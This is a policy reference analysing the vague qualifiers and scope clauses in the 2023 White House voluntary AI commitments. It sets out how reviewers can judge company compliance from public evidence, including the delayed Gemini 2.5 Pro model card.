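# Hedged wording in the 2023 White House AI commitments and how to judge compliance from public evidence

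## What the companies promised and why compliance is hard to judge

The White House AI commitments are eight voluntary pledges on the safety, security and trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. Sixteen companies made them to US President Joe Biden's administration between July 2023 and July 2024. The pledges mainly concern generative AI models, programs that learn from large amounts of data to produce text, images, sound or video. Congress had not passed a law regulating these models, and the administration presented the pledges as a stopgap while it worked on rules.

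The companies, which this reference calls signatories, joined in three rounds. The White House's fact sheet of 21 July 2023, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, named the first seven: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) added eight more on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. This second group was more mixed. Cohere and Stability AI build models, but Nvidia mainly sells chips, Palantir sells data-analysis software, and Scale AI supplies labelled data that other developers train on. Apple joined last, on 26 July 2024, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (White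 House, 2024).

The first two groups signed different texts with the same eight headings. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), has a different rule on which models are covered and a few extra limiting phrases.

### The eight commitments

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously or to break its safeguards, to find weaknesses before someone else does. The red team may be the developer's own staff or outsiders, such as biologists who check whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

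A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Software companies used these programmes for ordinary security flaws long before anyone applied them to AI. A system card, or model card, is a document published with a model that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. Anthropic, for instance, publishes one with each new family of Claude models, including benchmark results and findings from safety evaluations and red-teaming.

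The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has two commitments under the heading of safety, two under security and four under trust. In plain terms:

1. Companies will red-team their major new models, using outside experts as well as their own staff, for dangers that range from help with biological weapons to bias.
2. They will work toward sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments.
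3. They will protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and against their own employees.
4. They will reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses in their AI systems, either through new bounties, contests or prizes or by adding AI to a bug bounty they already run.
5. They will build ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, such as watermarks (signals hidden in the content) or provenance data (a record of where it came from).
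6. They will publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, its limits, the uses it does and does not suit, and the safety tests they ran.
7. They will give priority to research on the harms AI can do to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. They will develop advanced AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer, and will support public education about AI.

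Outsiders can check some of these commitments much more easily than others. The week after the July announcement, the education company DeepLearning.AI sent its readers a letter, *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments!*, which described most of the commitments as unmeasurable but made an exception for watermarking. That is probably too strict, because a bounty attracts nobody unless the company advertises it, and the reports under the sixth commitment are public by definition. The letter also raised a broader worry that the White House and the companies could declare success without the companies doing much new. This worry is harder to dismiss because of what the drafters left out.

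### What the text leaves out

The commitments fill about three pages. They do not define terms such as "robust" or "major public releases", or set a threshold for compliance. On red-teaming, the companies promised a regime "drawing on independent domain experts", which could mean one biologist for an afternoon or fifty specialists for three months. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the most detailed study of compliance so far, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found no "decidable criteria" in the commitments for whether a company's actions suffice. They also point out that the same list covers companies in very different businesses, so firms that mostly do not develop models have promised to guard model weights.

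The commitments set no deadlines. The White House wrote that the companies were making them "immediately", which refers only to when they made the promise. Under the fifth commitment, for example, companies must add a watermark or provenance record only to content from systems they introduce after developing the marking technology, and they have no deadline for developing it. A company could therefore put off marking content for years without violating the commitment's wording.

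The text also assigns no agency to collect reports or inspect anything, and it sets no penalty for a company that falls short, although the administration promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. Wang and colleagues regard the lack of any monitoring mechanism as the commitments' main design flaw.

The biggest difficulty for outside observers is that only the sixth commitment requires companies to publish evidence of what they have done. The first includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures, but in the same reports that the sixth calls for. A company could therefore restrict access to its weights, run a strict programme against insider theft and brief the government on new dangers without publishing anything about it. Wang and colleagues accept this but still score companies on public disclosures, on the grounds that the pledges were themselves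 public and high-profile and that the companies say they favour transparency.

The companies did not have to state what they were already doing in July 2023. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* observed in late 2024 that they were likely to work on many of the subjects anyway. A company with good existing practices could therefore keep several of its promises by carrying on as before, so compliance does not show that the commitments had an effect. To separate compliance from effect, Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, describing the actions they took on each commitment.

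There is a case for the loose drafting. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argued in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that binding rules would take time to pass and that the commitments offered "some measure of accountability" in the meantime. In *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year later by the AI policy publication Transformer, several people said the pledges were faster and more flexible than legislation and gave policymakers a look at prototypes of possible rules. The drafters called safety evaluation "an open area of scientific inquiry", and it is hard to see how anyone could have written a defensible pass mark for red-teaming in the summer of 2023.

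This defence works reasonably well for the missing thresholds but much less well for the missing duty to report, since a company can state which tests it ran, on which model and when, even before the science is settled. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy advocacy group, complained to Transformer that even where companies claimed comprehensive red-teaming, outsiders didn't know the results or exactly what the testers were looking for.

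### Where the commitments stand now

Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 that built on the commitments, and President Donald Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The rescission did not end the commitments, because they were promises by the companies rather than a president's instructions, and fifteen of the sixteen companies had made them before the order existed. Wang and colleagues, writing after the rescission, confirm that nobody undid them. According to the text, the companies intend the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force.

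It is less certain whether the companies still feel bound by the pledges. After Trump's election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all sixteen if they would stick to them. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Amazon, IBM, OpenAI and Salesforce sent general statements about responsible AI or about working with the government, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The article includes no response from the other seven.

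A few months later the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted the commitments from its website. According to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour them. By late August 2025 Anthropic was listing them among its voluntary commitments. The deletion apparently did not mean that Anthropic had withdrawn from the commitments, so a change to a web page is weak evidence about whether a promise still holds.

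In September 2026 the Trump administration obtained new voluntary promises from AI companies. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Five of the six also signed the 2023 commitments; xAI never publicly joined them. The new accord also leaves enforcement to the companies, as the headline of PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) suggests. Because the accord is voluntary, it is not a regulation and does not by itself end the 2023 commitments under their own terms.

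On 4 December 2026 the White House said that companies would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This plan may turn out easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which include neither a date nor an auditor.

### Four questions for a reviewer

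No official monitor checks whether the companies kept the commitments, so that job falls to reviewers, who can be anyone outside the companies. A reviewer has to decide what the company promised, which of its models the promise covered, what would count as proof, and what the available evidence shows. Two careful reviewers can disagree on any of these questions, and readers can't tell which from the final verdicts alone.

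The first commitment lists "the capacity for models to make copies of themselves" among the risks that red-teaming should address. Transformer reported in 2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. It is unclear whether this broke the commitment, because the companies promised to give the subject "significant attention", which may or may not require a dedicated test. The July text also applies only to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, so judging compliance requires deciding whether a particular Microsoft or Meta model met that threshold.

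Compliance is also hard to prove, because the evidence consists of one spokesperson's statement about Meta and, for Microsoft, the lack of any sign of a test. The Meta spokesperson told Transformer that the company did not test specifically for self-replication but did assess its models for autonomous cyber capabilities, which one could consider a precursor. Some reviewers would accept that as attention to the risk and others would not, so "Meta broke its promise" and "Meta kept its promise in a weak form" are both defensible readings.

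Four reviews matter most for what follows:

- In July 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each commitment, and heard back from all except Inflection.
- The same year Transformer drew on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed companies' safety efforts for the website AI Lab Watch, and called adherence "patchy".
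- The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked companies about the White House commitments in December 2024, but the ratings in the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) cover a different pledge, the AI Elections Accord that 27 companies signed in Munich.
- Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered each one for all sixteen companies, from documents the companies had made public by the end of 2024.

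These reviewers used different evidence. Heikkilä, a journalist, used replies from companies and comments from outside researchers. The Brennan Center also relied on what companies reported, and explains in *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) that it accepted their claims as truthful without checking them independently. Wang and colleagues excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score through what it published. Transformer did use such material, including a whistleblower's account in the *Washington Post* of OpenAI rushing its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week. That account could not have lowered OpenAI's score under Wang and colleagues' rules.

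## What each qualifier allows a company to do

In the second commitment, on information sharing, the companies promised to "engage closely" with governments, civil society and academia, "as appropriate". That qualifier lets each company decide how much engagement is enough. Nearly every commitment contains similar qualifiers, but they differ a good deal in what they permit, and the weakest-sounding ones are not always the hardest for a reviewer to assess.

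A reviewer can compare the qualifiers by reading each promise in two ways. The minimum reading requires the least a company could do and still plausibly claim to have complied, while the maximum reading requires the most a reader could reasonably expect from the same words. A company has clearly broken a promise only if it does less than the minimum, so the reviewer needs to know whether any public fact could show that.

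The table sorts the main qualifiers in the White House's July 2023 text into six kinds.

| Kind of qualifier | Exact words | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Discretion | "as appropriate" | 2 and 5 |
| Effort in place of a result | "Work toward"; "commit generally to"; "agree to support" | 2; 7; 8 |
| Permission in place of a duty | "can facilitate" | 2 |
| Standard with no measure | "significant attention"; "appropriately secure"; "robust" | 1; 3; 3 and 5 |
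| Exception for disclosure | "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose" | 6 |
| Choice of alternatives | "establish or join"; "bounty systems, contests, or prizes"; "provenance and/or watermarking systems" | 2; 4; 5 |

### Discretion and effort

"As appropriate" occurs twice in the July text. The second use is in the fifth commitment, where the companies pledged to work with industry peers and standards bodies on ways to tell AI-generated media from other media. The similar phrase "where appropriate" occurs in neither the July nor the September version, so quoting the commitments that way is a mistake. The difference is small, but "where appropriate" would let a company decide whether to act at all, while "as appropriate" more naturally concerns how and how much it acts. "As appropriate" does not limit the promises on red-teaming, model weights, bounties or public reports,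 so it would be unfair to describe the whole document as a promise to do whatever the companies think appropriate.

Compliance with the pledge on standards might range from sending one employee to an occasional meeting to doing sustained technical work and adopting the resulting standard. Evidence of compliance is easy to find. Wang and colleagues report that six of the eight signatories with audio or visual models sit on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that develops provenance standards. Apple and Stability AI have no affiliation with it, but that does not prove a breach, because either company could have judged a different body more suitable. Probably only a public refusal to work with anyone would prove one.

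Promises of effort are looser. In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally to" empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing AI's risks. A company could claim to have done this by pointing to one research paper, one new privacy setting and an existing team. A hopeful reader might expect steady funding and safety staff with the power to delay a launch. Wang and colleagues single out this commitment as the clearest case of vagueness. They point out that "protecting children" could mean stopping a model from producing sexual images of children, or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, so a company might do only one of these.

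The most likely public evidence of a breach would be a company closing its trust and safety team. Brandie Nonnecke, founding director of a technology policy lab at UC Berkeley, cited recent cuts to such teams as a reason for scepticism in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023). Those cuts came before the promise. A company that made similar cuts afterwards would have trouble reconciling them with "empowering", but it could still reply that other staff had taken over the work and that one reorganisation does not break a general commitment.

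The eighth commitment is just as easy to meet. The companies agreed to "support" research on problems such as climate change and cancer, and a company can do that with a single grant.

### Standards with no measure

By this report's count, the word "robust" appears five times in the eight commitments, excluding "robustness". Two uses are in background remarks about red-teaming. The companies acknowledged that "robust red-teaming is essential", but they never promised that theirs would be robust. They promised a regime that is "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed", which is no easier to measure. The other three uses concern programmes against insider threats and the marking of AI-generated content.

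The commitment on insider threats does set a standard: a company's programme must be consistent with the protection it gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Because that standard depends on each company's existing practice, a company that guards its other secrets badly could guard its model weights badly too and still comply, whereas a large cloud provider with a long-established security department would have to do far more. Outsiders usually can't compare the two sets of protections because they see neither.

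Even a theft of model weights would not prove that a company broke its commitment. The companies promised an "appropriately secure environment" that would "reduce the risk" of unsanctioned release, and no environment removes that risk. The third commitment is much firmer where it requires companies to limit access to people "whose job function requires it". A leaked list showing that the sales department could download the weights would be hard to reconcile with that limit, but a reviewer who relies only on what companies publish would not use such a list.

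"Significant attention" applies to the five subjects that red-teaming should address, from chemical weapons to discrimination. A company could do as little as discuss each subject internally and write a short memo, or as much as have specialists run a dedicated test for each one. A company that admitted to ignoring a subject would have broken its promise, but any other case is open to argument, as the dispute over Meta and self-replication showed.

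Watermarks are different because outsiders can test them. A researcher can crop, compress or photograph a marked image and check whether the mark survives. But the drafters did not specify which of these treatments a "robust" mark must withstand, so showing that a mark is fragile does not prove that the company broke its commitment.

### What companies may withhold

Under the sixth commitment, companies' public reports should cover their safety evaluations "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". Some exception is justified because a detailed account of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack could help a real attacker.

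The exception's scope is less clear. The phrase is in a parenthesis about "areas such as dangerous capabilities", so it may cover only evaluations of that kind, but a company might read it as covering every safety evaluation. Under the least demanding reading, the company publishes its results on bias and does not mention that it ran bioweapons tests. Under the most demanding reading, it names every test, outlines the method, gives the overall result and withholds only the details that would help someone cause harm.

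A reviewer can rarely show that a company abused this exception, because the report doesn't show which tests were omitted. Comparison with other companies helps somewhat. If several developers publish their results on the same kind of test and no harm follows, another developer will find it harder to argue that publishing would be irresponsible, though the company still makes that judgement itself.

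The companies firmly "commit to publish reports", but the reports only "should include" the listed contents, and a company's lawyer could treat "should" as guidance. But the first commitment's promise to disclose "red-teaming and safety procedures" in those reports has no exception for sensitive material. A report may therefore be acceptable without the bioweapons results, but it falls short if it contains nothing about how the company red-teamed the model. Anyone can check this by reading the report, after first showing that the release was "significant" or "major" enough for the commitments to cover it.

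The introduction to the July text is stricter than the commitments. In it, the White House wrote that companies have a duty to test their systems and to make "the results of those assessments public", without any exception. But this passage comes before the numbered list, and the September text does not include it, so it is better evidence of what the public heard than of what the companies promised.

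### Alternatives and exclusions

A promise to do one thing or another is easier to keep than a promise to do both, but it isn't necessarily harder to check. A company could keep the fourth commitment, on rewards for reporting flaws, with just a single contest and a small prize. At most, a reader could expect a permanent, well-funded programme that pays for reports of unsafe behaviour as well as security flaws. A company would have to advertise such rewards, so if a reviewer finds no bounty, contest or prize, and any bug bounty programme the company already runs excludes AI, the company has almost certainly broken the promise. Scores for this commitment depend heavily on how the reviewer treats the "or".

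The fifth commitment combines alternatives with a set of exclusions. Companies may use provenance data, watermarks or both, and several kinds of content need neither:

- AI-written text needs no mark, because the commitment covers only "audio or visual content".
- Content that is "readily distinguishable from reality" needs no mark. The drafters gave no example, but an obvious cartoon would presumably qualify.
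- Content that a company designs to be easily recognisable as its own system's output needs no mark. The example given is the default voice of an AI assistant.
- Older systems need no mark, nor do systems that are not publicly available or that fall outside the commitments' scope.

The companies also need not include any information that identifies the user. This protects users' privacy without making a reviewer's work harder, because the mark should still identify the service or model that made the content.

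At the minimum, then, a company could attach provenance data to realistic images from its newest generator and do nothing else. Such data is easy to lose, since a screenshot does not copy the record attached to the image file. At the maximum, every realistic image, video and voice would carry a mark that survives ordinary editing, and anyone could check a suspicious file. The companies promised to develop "tools or APIs" (an API lets one program query another) for checking whether their systems made a given item, but they did not promise to let the public use either.

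Despite these exclusions, the fifth commitment is one of the few that an outsider could show a company broke. A reviewer could generate a photorealistic image with a covered system released after the company developed its marking technology, then look for a mark or a provenance record. Finding neither would be evidence that the company broke the commitment. The main complication is that some watermarks can be detected only with the company's own detector.

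### The information-sharing commitment, word by word

The second commitment contains four of the six kinds of qualifier, so it repays a slower reading. Its opening sentence breaks down as follows:

- "Work toward": The companies promised to move in a direction. A company that held talks about sharing and then shared nothing could still say that it had worked toward it.
- "information sharing": The drafters did not specify that the information must be new or private. A published model card is information, and publishing it is a form of sharing. Wang and colleagues rejected this reading and gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure.
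- "among companies and governments": The "and" suggests that both should take part, but "among" does not oblige each company to share with each government, or even to send as well as receive. Wang and colleagues asked about companies and governments separately. Nine of the sixteen signatories met their test for sharing with other companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met it for sharing with government.
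- "regarding trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities": These subjects are broad enough that almost any exchange between safety teams would count. An emergent capability is usually one that appears in a model without its developers having planned for it.
- "attempts to circumvent safeguards": This is the most concrete item. Developers regularly see users trying to trick their models into ignoring safety rules, so a company with a popular model could hardly claim to have nothing to share.

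The sentence contains no frequency or date. The text below it adds one firm duty, to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" for developing shared safety standards. The drafters wrote only that this forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and threats. "Can" permits the exchange without requiring it, so a company that shares nothing does not breach this wording. Wang and colleagues still made the exchange one of their 30 questions, and nine of the sixteen companies lost a point for not doing something that, on a strict reading, they had never promised.

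Under the loosest reading, a company could comply by joining one standards body, meeting government officials now and then, and keeping what it knows about dangerous capabilities to itself. Under the strictest reading, developers would regularly and confidentially warn one another, and several governments, about new risks soon after finding them. Public evidence would clearly prove a breach only if it showed that a company belonged to no forum at all. Wang and colleagues found that all sixteen companies had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a US government agency set up. All of them have therefore met the one duty that outsiders can check, but outsiders can see little of the information sharing that the commitment is named for.

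### What the September text added

The White House added more limits for the second group of signatories. The most important is in the first commitment, where the five red-teaming subjects need significant attention only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for a company whose model only produces speech and could not help anyone make a chemical weapon. But a company could also sell a general-purpose model as a customer-service tool and argue that biology is irrelevant to the use case, even if the model answers biology questions well.

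The first and second commitments also contain an added requirement of consistency with "privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations". This addition is weaker than it looks because, strictly speaking, neither sentence it appears in imposed a duty that it could remove. The sentence in the first commitment says that companies "understand" that red-teaming is essential, and the one in the second describes what the forum "can facilitate". Companies choose their own contracts, however, so one could in principle sign a confidentiality agreement and then cite it as a reason for silence.

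The new introduction also states that "different AI actors have different responsibilities" depending on their roles. It does not specify which actors have which responsibilities, so each company had to work out its own.

### Arguments for and against loose wording

The usual defences of loose wording justify some of these qualifiers much better than others. Signatories, too, argued that the science was young. VentureBeat's *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards* quotes Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Inflection when it signed, calling the announcement a "small but positive first step" and the work of making AI trustworthy "still only in its earliest phase". This is a fair excuse for "significant attention", but it does little to justify "commit generally to", because a company does not need new science to list the steps it will take to protect children.

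Another defence is that the companies differed widely. Seamans, in *Making Sense of Tech Companies’ AI Commitments to the White House*, noted that even the first seven were a mix of large technology companies and start-ups, and that every commitment involved trade-offs. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, in a column excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Do the White House’s A.I. Commitments Stack Up?*, wrote that the companies included bitter rivals and that getting them to agree to anything was a step forward. Meta, for instance, was releasing the code of many of its models for anyone to use. It was reasonable to offer such a varied group a choice between a bounty and a contest, or between a watermark and a provenance record.

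Wang and colleagues criticise the text but also see benefits in flexibility. They say voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, pursue aims other than avoiding legal risk, and follow one set of practices across several countries. They also accept that complete openness about how a company protects its model weights could weaken that protection. This supports some exception to disclosure, but hardly one that lets a company conceal that it has withheld anything.

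Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Tech Brew in July 2023 that the vagueness of the commitments could reflect what the companies were willing to accept, and that the government should regulate instead of compromising with them. In the same article, Nonnecke said the companies wanted to help develop "the test by which they will be graded". The law firm Slaughter and May objected that year that the commitment gave no detail on who would do the testing.

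It is hard to tell from the text whether Bender is right. The September additions fit her account, since the limits multiplied as more companies joined. They also fit the innocent explanation that the drafters adjusted the wording to suit the newcomers' different businesses. The companies do not seem to have gotten everything they wanted in the July text, because "as appropriate" is missing from several of the more expensive promises.

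The best reply to the case for flexibility is from Wang and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that drafters can tell companies roughly what they want without being too prescriptive. They suggested keeping the public document short and plain and putting the details in an appendix. This seems right. An appendix could have defined "external red-teaming" as testing by at least a certain number of outside specialists with access to the model before release, and still left companies free to choose the specialists and the methods.

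Loose wording may also make a commitment harder to enforce legally. DWT warned in 2023 that companies that failed to keep the commitments could face action from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which has treated broken public promises as unfair or deceptive practices. But to call a promise deceptive, the agency would presumably need to show what the company promised, which would be easier for "limiting access to model weights" than for "work toward".

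Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023). On this view, imprecise wording is tolerable in a stopgap. It is harder to tolerate now that reviewers are still using the same wording more than three years later.

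### Have drafters changed their habits?

On 12 September 2024, the White House announced voluntary commitments on image-based sexual abuse that named the companies responsible for each duty, a clear improvement on the single list of 2023 (White House, 2024). Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft and OpenAI committed to "responsibly sourcing" their training data and keeping abusive images out of it. All but Common Crawl, which collects web pages that others use as training data, also committed to stress-testing their models against producing such images.

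Wang and colleagues praise the 2024 commitments for this approach and cite the "differentiated obligations" of Meta and Microsoft, which run different platforms. The announcement supports this only in part, because most of the entries for these two companies describe work they had already done or were doing. Meta, for example, had removed around 63,000 Instagram accounts attempting financial sextortion, and Microsoft was running a pilot to keep known abusive images out of Bing's search results. The White House used the word "commit" for Snap and for the payment companies Cash App and Square, but not in its separate entries for Meta and Microsoft. A reviewer could check whether those entries were true, but they contain few promises that either company could later break.

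The same five model developers also kept the older kind of hedge when they committed to removing nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model". This was the most concrete of the three promises about training and testing, and the only one with a discretion clause. There may be legitimate exceptions, such as a medical model or a filter that has to recognise nudity, but a company could also comply by deciding that its main image model needed the images and keeping them all. An outsider who found nude images in the training data could not prove a breach without knowing the company's reasons.

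Governments and companies adopted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories and noted that they had not agreed on shared risk limits. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the declaration stayed open to new endorsements, so the number of signatories depends on the date.

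The promise on outside testing in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is more heavily hedged than anything in the 2023 text. Developers commit to support evaluation by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never used outside evaluators could argue that continuing without them is consistent with its existing practices, so it is hard to think of a public fact that would prove a breach. A hopeful reader, however, would expect an independent evaluation of every powerful model before release.

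Other parts of the declaration are firmer. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, with no exception for information that would be irresponsible to publish. They also promise mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Whether a company has such a mechanism is a yes-or-no question, though outsiders may struggle to find the answer. Elsewhere, the signatories jointly promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". That phrase has no "where appropriate", so the declaration contains both a strict and a loose promise on outside testing. The signatories did not explain how the two fit together.

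Different people drafted the Paris Call and the White House commitments, so comparing them is better evidence about documents of this kind than about any one government. But Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI signed both. In 2023 they promised to draw on independent experts when red-teaming "all major public releases of new models within scope", without the qualifier "as appropriate". For these four companies, the older promise on outside testing is stricter, provided that the models they release now are within its scope.

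## Deciding which models and releases were covered

Each White House text has a scope clause, which limits commitments that "mention particular models" to certain models. The clause affects five of the eight commitments: red-teaming, protection of model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, marking of AI-generated content, and public reports. The other three do not depend on any one model. If a reviewer finds no report on a model, the company has broken its promise only if the model was powerful enough for the promise to apply.

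### The two scope clauses

In July 2023 the White House limited the commitments to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It listed OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan as examples of that frontier, with OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for image generation. The commitments therefore covered only models more powerful than these. DWT also read the clause as applying only to the next generation of models. A company could keep selling the models it already had on the market that month without red-teaming or documenting them.

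The list has no entry for sound or video, although the fifth commitment includes a promise to mark AI-generated sound. A voice generator does only one thing, so it is hardly more powerful "overall" than GPT-4, and a strict reader could exempt every voice generator from that promise. The drafters can't have meant that, so it makes more sense to compare each model with the best of its own kind.

In September, the White House changed the comparison for the second group of signatories, whose promises cover models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company". The change was probably necessary, because few of these companies were likely to build the strongest model in the industry, and the July clause would have covered almost none of their models. But it also put a stricter rule on weaker developers. Cohere has to red-team a major new model that is more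 powerful than its own previous best, even if many rivals sell stronger ones. The July promises don't cover a new Google or OpenAI model, even one far stronger than Cohere's, if another company already has a better one.

Both clauses also contain the word "current", which could refer to the frontier in July 2023 or the frontier when a company releases its model. The first reading covers every later model that beats GPT-4, while the second covers only models that lead the industry when released.

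The fixed reading fits the wording slightly better, since the drafters explained the frontier as "any currently released models" and then named some. But the moving reading fits the purpose better, because a threshold fixed in 2023 would now cover many small, cheap models, and the companies are unlikely to have meant to hire outside experts for each of them. Critics have also tended to use the moving reading, comparing a new model with rivals released the same month. A reviewer should say which reading a verdict depends on, because the verdict often changes with the reading.

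### Three models under each clause

The table applies both July readings and the moving version of the September clause to three real models. All three developers signed the July text, so the last column shows only what difference the September clause would have made.

| Model | July clause, frontier of July 2023 | July clause, frontier at release | September clause, company's best at release |
|---|---|---|---|
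| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft, December 2024) | Unclear | Not covered | Probably covered |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is clearly covered. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* that the model led Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, with 1437 points against 1406 for a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also meets the September test, because Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) describes it as the company's "most advanced model for complex tasks".

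Phi-4 is a small language model that did not beat the best models of late 2024, but it was arguably the best model Microsoft had built itself. The July clause excludes Phi-4 if the clause's threshold is read as moving when better models are released, though the September clause would have covered it.

It is hard to decide whether GPT-4.1 was covered because "overall more powerful" has no measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* compares the model with o1 and o3-mini, two earlier OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1 solved 54.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, more than o1 (41.0%) or o3-mini (49.3%). It scored lower than both on AIME, a mathematics competition (48.1% against 74.3% and 87.3%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (66.3% against 75.7% and 77.2%). On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge,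 its 90.2% fell between o1's 91.8% and o3-mini's 86.9%.

Whether GPT-4.1 was "overall" stronger than o1 and o3-mini depends on how much weight the coding test gets. With all four tests weighted equally, GPT-4.1 comes last of the three models. If coding gets more weight and the other three tests share the rest equally, GPT-4.1 overtakes o1 when coding makes up about 48% of the total, and o3-mini at about 75% (own calculation from OpenAI's scores). A company that sells mainly to programmers could defend a weight of 48%, but hardly one of 75%.

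### "Major" and "significant" releases

To be covered, a release must be "major" or "significant" as well as in scope. The companies promised red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope" and reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The drafters did not define either adjective or explain why they used two. A release may be "major" without being "significant", but they probably meant the same thing by both.

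How much the adjectives narrow the commitment depends on how "current" is read. If only a new industry leader is in scope, it is hard to think of a release that would be insignificant, except perhaps a test version for a few hundred people. If every model better than GPT-4 is in scope, which releases are covered depends mostly on the adjectives, and each company decides for itself how to apply them.

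The word "public" is clearer. Neither promise covers a model that a company uses only internally, however powerful it is. A model that anyone can use by signing up or paying is public in the ordinary sense, even if it reaches developers before the general public. The commitments make no exception for "experimental", "preview" or "beta" versions.

Like the other commitments, the promise to publish reports has no deadline, an omission that became important in the spring of 2025. The July introduction treats testing a product before release and publishing the results as one duty, which suggests that a report should come out with the model, but the sixth commitment does not mention timing.

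### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, at first labelling it "Experimental". Within days, Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* quoted the July clause, pointed to Google's description of the model as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks", and concluded that the model was clearly in scope. Transformer asked Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, for comment but had received none by publication.

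On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no report a week later, and judged that the model "almost certainly" fell within the White House commitments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, told them that companies failing to meet even their basic transparency promises were releasing models too quickly.

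Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, by which time the model was labelled "Preview". A company spokesperson called any suggestion that Google had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google said it would publish a more detailed technical report once the model was generally available, and that it would publish one such report per model family.

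Google's position has some merit. A preview may still change, so a full report could be out of date by the time most customers get the model. Google also limited what people could do with the preview and published a card within about three weeks. A late report still counts under a literal reading of the commitment.

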